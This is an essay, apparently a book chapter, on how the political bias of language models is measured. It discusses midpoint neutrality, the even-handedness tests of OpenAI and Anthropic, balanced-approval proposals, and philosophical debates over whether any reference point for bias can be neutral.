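The midpoint of a scale is also a position. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views lie between left and right and are political views like the others. People hold them, argue for them and vote for them. Keeping quiet does not avoid the problem, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Hall made a related point to Harrison: neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. (Feminist critics of neutrality take this argument further.)

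A defender of the centre can reply that a moderate answer is at least closer to both poles than they are to each other. That argument works for a question like how high taxes should be, but it works badly for the death penalty, which a state either has or does not have. A compromise, such as keeping it for a single crime, would be a third policy that might please neither side. Even where there is a midpoint, its political meaning depends on the questionnaire's wording.

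An average score at the midpoint can also hide extreme views. Suppose a questionnaire has four items with answers from 1 to 5. One model answers 3, 3, 3, 3 and another answers 1, 5, 1, 5. Both average 3, the midpoint, but the second model might want to nationalise the banks and abolish income tax, and hardly anyone would call it centrist. Each of its answers is two points from the midpoint, while all of the first model's answers are at the midpoint. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a model that scores in the perfect middle got there through consistent centrism or through diverse views that cancel out.

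Some political questions also have factual answers, which need not lie in the political middle. The same post gives tariffs as an example. There is ample evidence that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it. Now that much of the party favours tariffs, a model that reports the evidence will look left-leaning, although neither the evidence nor the model has changed. In 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem, but Hall uses the case to show that neutrality and truth can conflict. The executive order requires both, and neither it nor Vought's memo specifies which takes priority.

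The simplest response is to keep factual questions off value scales, but many questions mix facts and values. Whether to impose tariffs depends on what they do to prices and on how much a country should pay to keep an industry. A model should report the evidence on prices whichever side it supports, and the argument for neutrality applies only to the question of how much to pay.

### Treating opposed requests alike

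These problems arise because the centre view assigns the model a position. The refined version gives that up and looks at how the model treats people on either side. The older view asks for this:

model score − scale midpoint = 0

Equal treatment asks for something else:

quality of help for one side − quality of help for the other = 0

The second formula's reference point for each answer is the answer the other side would get, rather than a midpoint or a national average.

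OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, covers 100 topics in US politics and culture, with five questions on each: one neutral, two mildly slanted to the left or right, and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question is why "we" fund racist border militarization while children die seeking asylum, and the charged conservative one is why the military does not stop an invasion. OpenAI's principle is that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant". The model may pick up the user's tone, but its reasoning, facts and coverage of viewpoints should stay neutral.

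OpenAI defines a model as biased if it dismisses the user's viewpoint, amplifies the user's slant, presents political opinions as its own, covers one side selectively, or declines a political question without a valid reason. A model that announced its own moderate opinions would count as biased under this definition, although it would score perfectly on a scale that treats the midpoint as ideal.

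Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores for less bias. Among the older models, o3 had the worst average, at 0.138, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, but this is partly because few people ask it slanted political questions.

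Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This may be a real asymmetry in the models, but it may also come from the questions, which are not mirror images. On immigration, someone had to judge that two questions were equally slanted when the mildly liberal one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants at the southern border and the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border.

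Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of closely matched requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing perspectives, such as an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two responses. A pair would score low if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The test separately records refusals and whether the model acknowledges opposing views.

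In Anthropic's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Small differences between these scores mean little because Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others without. The companies have since replaced these models.

Grok's score is the most informative because, in the same year, Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be correct, since Anthropic's test measures whether a model argues equally well for whichever side the user picks, while the survey respondents saw what Grok says when nobody has picked a side. A model can therefore treat both sides equally and still lean in its own answers, so a developer who cares about influence on voters has to check both.

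Hall objects that OpenAI and Anthropic used their own models as graders. A model may fail to detect a bias that it shares, and in the survey research, models' ratings of slant often differed from people's. Anthropic checked its grader against others, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This answers only part of the objection, because models' ratings can match one another and still differ from the public's.

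Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes the remaining disagreements between GPT-5 and Claude as graders. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was friendly and neutral but never did what the user had asked. It also passed pairs in which both responses were useful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pairs. The graders had the same instructions, so even two models could interpret "equal" differently.

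### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes that the people who disagree make the decision instead of the grader. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly represents their view, given that it may include other views too, rather than whether they agree with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all major participants accept the description of their views.

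In this invented example, a model can give four answers to a question about income differences, and 60% of the public is on the left:

| Answer | Left approves | Right approves | Lower of the two | Whole public approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the left's case | 85% | 30% | 30% | 63% |
| Covers both cases briefly | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Covers both cases in detail | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
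| Evades the question | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first answer would win a simple count of the public, because the left is larger (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 30 = 63). Stray's rule excludes it by giving both sides the same weight whatever their size. The evasive answer gets equal but low approval from the two sides, which is why the rule requires maximum approval as well as equal approval. The choice between the other two depends on how strictly one reads "equal". The brief answer wins with 55% if the percentages have to match exactly, but the detailed answer wins with 58% if what counts is the approval that both sides reach. Stray's wording supports either reading, but it would be odd to choose the answer that both sides like less for the sake of an exact tie.

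Stray worried that on the most bitter issues, the highest approval any answer could get from both sides might be very low. He guessed that perhaps no answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide would get more than 20% approval from each side. People who care intensely about a conflict tend to see even careful reporting as hostile. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the first large test, had more encouraging results. It covered 20 political issues, and on each of them some AI answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. On school vouchers and hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70. Answers written from a person's own side scored around 0.75, and those from the opposite side scored below 0.5. Balanced answers therefore lowered each side's approval somewhat, but much less than answers from the opposite side did.

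Stray argues for equal treatment because the people on both sides deserve equal respect, and does not assume that their arguments are equally good. A balanced answer may change many minds, and that is acceptable if both sides thought the presentation fair.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think that none of this can produce complete neutrality. They also argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. Neutrality is also hard to verify, whether it is judged by consequences, which nobody can fully foresee, or by a developer's intentions, which nobody can fully know. Models take on the leanings of their training text and raters, and because their outputs vary at random, even a model that is neutral on average can give a particular user a slanted answer.

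They nevertheless want developers to aim for neutrality, and cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it can be a matter of degree. They propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to the behaviour of a whole system, and one to all the AI systems that people use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
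| Answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long answers, and someone must define "reasonable" |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the bias | A labelled bias can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats users and political topics alike | Answers ignore personal needs |
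| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes its leanings | Known leanings still influence people |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers |

If the political spectrum has no neutral point, it is unclear what an approximation gets closer to. The best answer is that each technique sets its own standard of neutrality. Uniform neutrality, for instance, requires the answer to stay the same when the user's location or party changes, and a researcher can measure how far a model falls short of that. But these standards conflict, since a model that mirrors every user's politics fully meets the standard of reflective neutrality but badly fails that of uniform neutrality. Fisher and colleagues therefore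 establish that a model can become more neutral in a particular respect, but not that one model is more neutral than another overall, and a developer still has to decide which respect matters.

The leading models of early 2025 already often used reasonable pluralism, the technique closest to Stray's proposal. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did so in 68.8% of its answers about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where Fisher and colleagues wanted a plain answer. They had decided in advance which questions called for several viewpoints, and they call those decisions subjective.

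### Which sides count

Every version of equal treatment still requires that decision. The invented example could also have a third camp, which wants to replace all benefits with a flat payment to everyone. The brief answer mentions this idea in a sentence and gets 50% approval from the new camp. The detailed answer leaves it out and gets 35%. These are now each answer's lowest approval from any side, so the winner changes from the detailed answer to the brief one, although nobody on the left or right has changed their mind.

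Stray recognises that it is difficult to choose which positions to include, and would include those that many people hold or that affect many people. There are usually more of these than a survey can handle, and Stray puts the practical limit at perhaps three to five groups. Someone could also manipulate the selection by making a fringe position look popular in the training data. Stray would give a flat-earther the best arguments for both a flat and a round earth, but would leave the debate out of answers to most other users.

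The Washington Post's test of June 2026 shows how much the selection can matter. Schaul used the questions from the perceived-slant study, asked for answers of at most 30 words, and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, against 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, which counted as balance in this test.

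The LessWrong post repeated the test for two of the models and removed its restrictions one after another:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| As the Washington Post reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Most of the fall comes from the instructions, since 30 words leave little room for a second opinion. But the last step changes only the list of questions. The post kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That excluded conquest, which most Republicans do not support, and it halved GPT-5.5's figure. The rule is sensible, but nothing about the models makes 30% the right threshold, and a different one would have produced a different figure.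 (GPT-5.5 was also less balanced than 15.8% suggests. When the post counted answers that covered both sides but preferred one, 72.6% leaned at least somewhat to the left.)

The rule also defines the two sides by the American parties, as most of these tests do. According to the post, even conservatives widely support public health care in most English-speaking countries. A model that gives equal space to the cases for and against public health care treats Democrats and Republicans alike, but gives users in those countries a lopsided picture of their own politics.

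## The case that no reference point is neutral

A test that gives equal space to Democrats and Republicans is balanced by American standards, and a British user would soon notice that somebody chose those standards. A group of critics, many of them feminist philosophers of science, think the same is true of every test. In their view there is no neutral place to measure from, and researchers who believe they have found one have lost sight of where they are standing. (Fisher and colleagues argue that a model's answers cannot be fully neutral, whereas this argument is about the yardstick.)

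These critics often say there is no "view from nowhere". The phrase comes from a philosopher who thought such a view was worth pursuing, and its meaning has changed a good deal since.

### Where the phrase comes from

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase "the view from nowhere" famous with his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. People can think about the world from a vantage point that is, in Nagel's words, "nowhere in particular", but each of them also sees it as a particular person in a particular place. Bernard Williams's review in the London Review of Books, *A Passion for the Beyond*, quotes the book's unifying problem, which is how to combine these two views.

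Much of the argument was already in Nagel's (1979) lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, which treat objectivity as a method. People notice that their view of something depends partly on where they stand, so they step back and form a new view that includes themselves and the old view. They can then repeat the step. Physics is the great success of this method. People first realised that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then saw that the properties that cause these perceptions also affect other objects, and exist when nobody perceives them. Finally, they tried to describe those properties without mentioning how anything looks or feels to a human. A creature with quite different senses could understand the result if it could do mathematics.

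Nagel thinks that stepping back also works for some values. Suppose a man in hospital with severe burns understands why his own pain is a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why the pain of the man groaning in the next bed should matter to him. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful and anyone looking on from outside can see that it is bad. He reaches this detached verdict without looking for a point halfway between people who mind the other man's pain and people who don't.

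The method also has limits. Even a complete science of a cockroach's sense of taste would not tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. Some reasons make sense only from inside a way of life. Nagel does not think marathon runners are irrational, for example, but he finds their values completely alien and hopes that this will not change. He also warns against "false objectification", which turns personal tastes and prejudices into "cosmic values". Treating a national average as the position every model ought to hold, without saying so, is a modest example.

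Two years after Nagel's book, the historian of science Donna Haraway attacked the idea of a gaze from nowhere. *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) calls it the "god trick" of seeing everything while being nowhere oneself. Every eye and every instrument picks up some things and misses others; a dog, for example, sees few colours. If someone presents a picture without saying what produced it, nobody can hold them to account for what it leaves out. Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", partly because people can check and correct a view more easily when they know where it comes from.

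Sandra Harding, another feminist philosopher of science, called her version of this idea "strong objectivity". In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that ordinary scientific checks are good at catching values on which researchers differ, because a colleague who does not share an assumption is likely to notice it, but bad at catching values that everyone in the field shares. She therefore wants researchers to examine their own position as critically as their subject, and to start their questions from the lives of people whom the field has left out. Signs' *In Memoriam* for Harding recalls that the scientific establishment found it paradoxical that knowledge from the margins could make science more objective, but tests of political slant illustrate her point. A Democrat and a Republican who wrote a questionnaire together would catch each other's loaded wording, but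 they might not notice a shared assumption that public health care is a left-wing cause.

In a 2010 essay on the blog PressThink, Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, borrowed the phrase from Nagel to criticise reporters who place themselves between two parties and offer that position as proof of their impartiality. Many people now know the phrase in Rosen's sense. Rosen does not object to objectivity in the sense of checking facts and accepting unwelcome ones. But a position between two parties depends entirely on where the parties stand. If they stand at 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, a reporter midway between them stands at 3. If the second party moves to 5, the reporter moves to 3.5 without having learned anything about the subject.

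Rosen and Nagel use "the view from nowhere" in almost opposite senses. Nagel asks which reasons still hold when people discount their own position, and the answer may well lie at one end of a scale. Rosen's reporter only asks what positions other people hold. Rosen's criticism fairly applies to anyone who treats the scale midpoint as impartial, but it does not refute Nagel, who never defended the midpoint.

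### The argument in steps

Applied to value scales, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Someone picks every reference point, and picks it for a purpose.
2. The choice favours some positions, because those near the reference point look normal and those far from it look like deviations.
3. An author who leaves the choice unstated presents the reference point as nobody's choice.
4. So an unstated reference point favours some positions while appearing to favour none.

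The first premise is hard to deny. Even the midpoint, which seems built into the questionnaire, depends on how someone worded the two poles. But the premise alone proves little, because people also chose sea level as the zero for heights, and it serves its purpose very well.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. An early audit of a language model's politics shows why this premise is plausible and hard to escape. In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) tested Delphi, an experimental model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained on crowd workers' moral judgements. Rystrøm compared its answers on American social issues with those of people who use ISideWith, a website that matches voters with parties. On a scale from 0 to 1, Delphi was 0.11 closer to Democrats than to the site's users as a whole, and 0.14 further from Republicans. Its confidence also bore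 no relation to how much people disagreed, so users with unpopular opinions could get a very confident answer that they were wrong. Rystrøm worries that developers who call such a model neutral make the dominant view look normal and push other views further to the margins.

The audit also needed a zero point, and used the average ISideWith user. Visitors to such sites tend to be younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. Rystrøm admits that this makes it hard to tell whether the lean is mainly in Delphi or in the website's data. A different group of users might have made Delphi look more moderate, or the Republicans less unusual.

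A reference point favours the positions near it only if readers take "near" to mean "normal". Bear and Knobe's experiments on normality suggest that people readily do so, but a careful reader of a well-labelled chart need not. The third premise holds for a headline that calls a model "left-leaning", but not for a report that puts it "0.4 to the left of country A". An author need not intend to deceive, and may simply have used the same reference point for so long that it no longer seems like a choice.

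### Relative to what?

In November 2026, the design researchers Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues applied this argument to the word "bias" in *From Bias to Positionality*. They argue that bias is a deviation from a standard, so calling something biased always assumes a standard, even an unstated one. When a computer system makes decisions, the standard can come from outside it. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an auditor can ask whether it would have accepted the same applicant with a different skin colour, and the law determines which answer is acceptable. But when someone asks a chatbot for a short story or for its thoughts on marriage, there is no decision to audit and no law to apply. Researchers often use the word anyway. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

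One of their examples is websites that require real names. A researcher could measure whether the software wrongly rejects some groups' names more often than others'. But to call a rejection wrong, somebody must have decided what a real name is, for instance the one on a passport or the one friends use. Whoever runs the website has to take a position on this, because removing the software's bias would not settle it.

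Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore want people to ask what perspective a model's output reflects. They call this the model's positionality, a term from the social sciences, where researchers often publish a short statement of their background and their relation to the people they study. Murray-Rust and colleagues do not think that models are people or have experiences. They use the term because users treat a chatbot's output as speech and often believe it more than they should.

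A model's position builds up in layers. Its developers collect text, train the model on it and then fine-tune its behaviour. Someone writes a system prompt, someone else builds an application, and a user starts a conversation. At each layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues separate who did the work, what they intended and what happened.

C4 is a large collection of web pages that developers have used to train language models. Its creators tried to keep out harmful content by dropping pages that contained words from a blocklist, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. A company that fine-tunes a C4-trained model to be respectful may therefore be starting with one trained on relatively little text in which gay people describe their own lives. A system prompt that tells the model to be neutral will not restore the missing pages. A researcher can then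 measure how far the model's answers on same-sex marriage are from a national average, but that measurement does not show what effect the filter had.

The upper layers matter as well. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to the Political Compass. If that holds more widely, a claim about "the model's position" means little unless it also describes how the conversation was framed.

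Their claim that nothing supplies a standard for general language use is a little too strong. When Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as the average American, the task supplied one. Anthropic's paired requests supply another, since they are a kind of counterfactual test, but somebody still had to choose the pairs, and ordinary conversations don't come with any. Researchers who want to call a model's opinions biased therefore still have to supply the standard themselves, and the argument needs only this narrower claim.

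### A view from everywhere

A month earlier, *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) had suggested a very different solution. If every person sees the world from a particular standpoint, perhaps a model trained on the writing of an enormous range of people could offer a "view from everywhere".

The idea builds on the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing the principles of a society without knowing who they would be in it. Someone who might turn out to be poor has no reason to rig the rules for the rich. But people cannot forget who they are, and a wealthy person who tries still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. Neuman points out that a language model has no class, nationality or childhood and loses nothing when taxes rise. A model might approach impartiality by accumulating descriptions of many identities, instead of setting identity aside as Rawls proposed.

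Neuman offers this as a hypothesis. A model that gives an impartial-sounding answer may be reasoning as Rawls hoped, but it may also be averaging its training text, repeating the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the inclusive language that its training rewarded. To distinguish these explanations, Neuman proposes giving models invented societies whose groups, called Orins, Belans and Taves, differ only in characteristics such as size, income and health. If a model's decisions change when the same groups get familiar labels, such as Christian and Muslim, it is reacting to associations with the labels.

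These are good tests of consistency, but a model could pass them while consistently applying a bad principle. Ignorance of one's identity doesn't determine which principle is right, either. As Neuman notes, the economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, in which people have an equal chance of being anybody, and concluded that society should maximise expected welfare. Rawls concluded that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Both were trying hard to be impartial, yet their principles could lead to quite different answers on a scale about redistribution.

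Murray-Rust and colleagues object that nobody encounters all of human culture in a chatbot. Someone chose a sample of it for the corpus, raters filtered that sample, and a company and its customers shaped the result further. They argue that the supposed view from everywhere is a view from a particular place, whose origin has been forgotten.

The problem would remain even with perfect records. In the invented example from the beginning, where higher numbers are further left, the model answered 4, and the averages were 3.6 in country A and 4.4 in country B. Suppose that these two countries are the whole world, that 80% of people live in B, and that A has produced 80% of the text.

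| How to weight the two countries | View from everywhere | Model's position |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4.24 | 0.24 to the right |
| By text | 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 3.76 | 0.24 to the left |
| Equally | 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 4.00 | At the reference point |

All three rows include everybody, but someone still has to decide how much each person's views count. That decision determines whether the model is rated as leaning left, right or neither.

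Neuman concedes most of this. Someone reweighting a model could weight people by number, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and would have to decide how much influence a hateful view deserves. Neuman writes that "there is no neutral answer" and calls reweighting a model an act of political philosophy. The paper recommends using models as advisers that compare perspectives, while the people affected correct them and keep the authority to decide. That role is sensible, and a model can fill it without representing every perspective.

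### Relativism and self-defeat

The feminist critics anticipated and reject the conclusion that, if no reference point is neutral, all are equally good and researchers may use whichever gives them the headline they want. Haraway describes relativism as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", and counts it as another god trick, because people who treat all positions as equal never have to answer for one. Harding accepts that beliefs depend on their social setting, but denies that they are all equally well supported. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as accountability to what is real, and says the tradition Harding helped found holds that some standpoints give better access to the truth than others.

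The purpose of a study rules out many reference points for a value scale. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot's views would seem foreign in Mexico should compare them with Mexicans' views, because an American survey would not answer that question. But this does not help when people disagree about the purpose itself, as they do about what a chatbot should say about taxes by default.

Standpoints help less with such questions than they do in science. People who have lived on benefits know things about the benefits system that questionnaire designers may not, and could point out that the most important items are missing. But two people who share all of this factual knowledge can still disagree about how far a government should even out incomes.

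Another complaint is that the argument defeats itself. If every claim comes from a standpoint, then so does this one, and people with a different standpoint can ignore it. Nagel later made a similar point against critics of reason, who have to use reason to make their case. This is a serious problem for the thesis that nothing is true except from some standpoint. But the four steps above require only that people choose reference points and that their choices affect who looks normal, which a socialist and a conservative can both check.

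The critics' positive advice is easier to challenge. Haraway prefers the view from below, partly because she thinks people without power are more likely to see through the god trick, and she wants knowledge that can help build "worlds less organized by axes of domination". These political aims may be good, but readers who think that tradition or free markets serve the powerless better will want an argument for them. Haraway concedes that the standpoints of subjugated people are not "innocent" and need as much critical examination as any other. Poor people also disagree about redistribution, so a researcher who starts from their lives still has to choose whose answer to use as the reference point.

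### Whether disclosure is enough

Rystrøm asks developers to state the biases they expect in a model instead of claiming neutrality, and Murray-Rust and colleagues want the people responsible for each layer to acknowledge their position as their own. Little of this happens now. Murray-Rust and colleagues say that companies generally keep system prompts secret and seldom report on a model's leanings before fine-tuning.

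Disclosing a reference point lets readers compare the model with other reference points. For example, a reader who knows the averages of countries A and B, and learns that a model is 0.4 to the left of A, can work out where the model stands relative to B. The label "left-leaning" alone doesn't give the reader enough information to do this.

But disclosure does not make the choice a good one. Suppose a company announces that it measures bias from the average opinion of its own employees. The announcement is honest, but it gives people in Texas or Nairobi no reason to regard distance from that average as a fault. Disclosure under the American purchasing rules has a similar gap, since an agency learns what it is buying but not whether the slant is acceptable.

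According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, people who own a position expose themselves to challenge, so disclosure does not end the matter. Someone who challenges a reference point will ask why it suits the purpose, and restating what it is will not answer them.

The justification an author needs therefore depends on the claim. To say "The model is 0.4 to the left of country A", an author needs a sound survey and some reason to be interested in country A. To say "The model is 0.4 too far to the left", the author also needs an argument that the model ought to match country A. If the author names the country without giving that argument, the verdict is visible but still unsupported.

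## The case that a reference point is only a coordinate

One view is that a reference point is only a coordinate, like the sea level from which surveyors measure heights. Recording a village's height as 400 metres doesn't imply that it ought to be higher or lower. Similarly, an author who writes "The model is 0.4 above the US average in 2024" makes no claim about where the model ought to be, and so doesn't have to defend one. A socialist and a libertarian who put the same question to the same model and used the same survey would get the same figure, whatever they thought of redistribution.

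Coordinates don't need a universal zero either. Germany measures heights from the North Sea and Switzerland from the Mediterranean, and the two zeros differ by 27 centimetres. The engineers who built a bridge between the countries at Laufenburg in 2003 knew this, but somebody applied the correction in the wrong direction, and the two sides ended up 54 centimetres apart. The mistake was purely one of arithmetic, and correcting it didn't require deciding which zero was better. Positions on taxes measured from two national averages can be converted in the same way, without deciding which country is right.

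Defenders of the coordinate view accept that people choose every reference point. But they think the choice makes nearby positions look normal only to people who misread the number, so their case depends largely on how readers actually interpret it.

### Describing and approving

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel distinguished characterizing judgements, which estimate how far something fits a recognised type, from appraising judgements, which express approval or disapproval in the light of some ideal. In his example, a physiologist who examines an animal's blood and concludes that it is anaemic is characterizing it. This can take skill, because anaemia has no sharp boundary and the evidence may be poor. A physiologist who adds that anaemia is undesirable is appraising. The first judgement does not imply the second, since a researcher who needs anaemic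 mice for an experiment will be pleased with the same diagnosis.

"The model is to the left of the average American" is a characterizing judgement. A progressive who welcomes it and a conservative who resents it can agree that it is true. Researchers also have to use judgement when they decide how to word a prompt or what to do with refusals, but a judgement about how to measure something need not express approval of anything. Critics sometimes miss this distinction and conclude that the resulting number must be a verdict.

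Robert Glaser, an American educational psychologist, drew a related distinction for school tests in 1963. A norm-referenced test compares a student with other students, while a criterion-referenced test compares the student with a standard of what they should be able to do. A learner driver may do better than 90% of the class and still be unable to park, or do worse than 90% of an excellent class and still be safe. An examiner deciding whether to issue a licence needs to know whether the learner can park, and the class ranking doesn't help much with that.

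A model's distance from a national average is a norm-referenced result, and so is its alignment score on OpinionQA. OpenAI's test of political bias is closer to a criterion-referenced one. It lists faults, such as dismissing the user's viewpoint, that a model can have or lack whatever the public thinks. Glaser's distinction shows where a hidden verdict goes wrong: someone has taken a norm-referenced result and read it as a failure to meet a criterion. (The name "norm-referenced" is unfortunate here. "Norm" means only the results of the comparison group, but people also use the word for rules.)

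Calculating distances from an average doesn't require approving of the average. Cowles and Knobe, in *The Average Isn't Normal*, take four people who watched 4, 0.5, 2.5 and 7 hours of television in a day. The average is 3.5 hours, and subtracting it from each figure leaves 0.5, −3, −1 and 3.5. Statisticians call this centring, and nobody has to decide how much television is too much in order to do it. The same subtraction produces a model's reported position.

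### Mixed claims

Characterizing is harder to separate from appraising when the words in a factual claim already contain a value judgement. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls such claims "mixed" in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*. They are empirical generalisations about things like well-being, health and freedom, whose definitions rely on a normative standard.

Suppose an economist claims that extra income raises people's well-being. Data can help test this claim, but the economist first has to decide what well-being is. It could be a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or some kind of flourishing that includes competence and good relationships. The definition can determine the result, because extra income might raise people's satisfaction and leave their daily mood unchanged. The economist can't choose a definition from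 the data alone, because the choice requires a view about what is good for people.

In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova contrasts mixed claims with other ways values enter science. Values can help a scientist choose between theories when the facts do not settle the matter, and they can affect how much evidence the scientist demands before accepting a result. In a mixed claim, the value judgement is part of what the claim is about, so more evidence will not remove it.

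Ernest Nagel's distinction suggests a reply. Once the economist has defined well-being as satisfaction with life, whether income raises it is a question of fact, and someone who thinks satisfaction is a shallow goal can still accept the answer. The reply is right, but it works only as long as people remember the definition. A minister who reads that money raises well-being is unlikely to take this to mean "money raises people's answers to a question about life satisfaction". The finding interests the minister because it seems to be about what is good for people.

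Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims. A science of well-being that never mentioned well-being would be of little use. In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that the field's legitimacy depends on making its value judgements openly, involving the people concerned, and attending to conflicts between values.

Studies of value scales measure a model's position, which an author can state without the word "biased". Leaving that word out removes only the verdict, while deleting "well-being" from the economist's claim removes its subject. The coordinate view therefore withstands Alexandrova's objection on scales where a reasonable person may hold the position at either end.

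This case does not hold everywhere. When Graham and colleagues found extreme views in their retrained model's replies, readers needed to know that something had gone badly wrong. A figure for how far those replies were from the national average would have concealed the main finding. The political philosopher Leo Strauss made the point more harshly in 1953, when he wrote that a description of a concentration camp that avoided the word "cruelty" would read as bitter satire.

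### Words that carry a verdict

"Biased" is the most familiar of these words, and it has neutral uses. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that in statistics it refers to the difference between an estimator and a standard. Electronics engineers deliberately bias part of a circuit to give it the right zero point to operate around. But people also use the word as an insult, so an author can measure bias in the statistical sense and leave readers to take it as criticism.

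Other common words have the same double use:

| Word | Comparison it can report | Verdict it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Differs from a stated standard | Unfair or defective |
| Misaligned | Answers differ from a population's | Acts against human wishes |
| Extreme | Near an end of the scale, or rare | Dangerous or unreasonable |
| Moderate | Near the midpoint, or between two parties | Sensible |
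| Representative | Has a population's response distribution | Entitled to speak for it |

Authors trying to be neutral usually notice words of blame but miss words of praise. If an author deletes "extreme" but keeps "moderate", readers will still learn which models to approve of.

"Extreme" and "moderate" are also ambiguous as descriptions. If 55% of a country strongly agree that the government should reduce income differences, a model that answers "strongly agree" is at the extreme end of the scale but gives the most common answer. If few people there choose the midpoint, a "moderate" model holds an unusual opinion. Even when a position is both rare and near the end of the scale, that doesn't show that it is wrong, since hardly anyone in Britain in 1850 thought that women should vote in parliamentary elections.

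Defining a term carefully helps only a little. Santurkar and colleagues explain in a note that they do not use "alignment" to mean "a single quantity that can be improved", but a reader who skips the note will probably understand it that way.

### Rewriting a sentence

An author can remove the verdict from a sentence in steps. Suppose that country A in the invented example is the United States in 2024, so that the average American answer is 3.6 and the model's is 4. A newspaper might begin with this:

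1. "The chatbot has a worrying left-wing bias on inequality."
2. "The chatbot has a left-wing bias on inequality." The author's alarm has gone, but "bias" still suggests a fault.
3. "The chatbot is left-wing on inequality." Nothing now suggests a fault, but the sentence makes the lean sound like a property of the chatbot alone.
4. "The chatbot is to the left of the average American on inequality." The reference point is now visible.
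5. "On a five-point question about inequality, the chatbot is 0.4 points to the left of the average American in 2024." A reader can now judge whether the gap is large.
6. "We asked the chatbot 100 times whether the government should reduce income differences. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), its average answer was 4.0. The average among American adults in 2024 was 3.6."

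The last version drops "inequality", a word people use more often to complain about income differences than to defend them. It also drops "left", since whether agreement is left-wing is a separate claim. It gives only the comparison, and readers can do the subtraction themselves. However, it is longer, and many readers would find "left" helpful. The fifth version is good enough for most purposes. The most important change is in the fourth, because readers who know what the author compared the chatbot with can ask how it would compare with another country.

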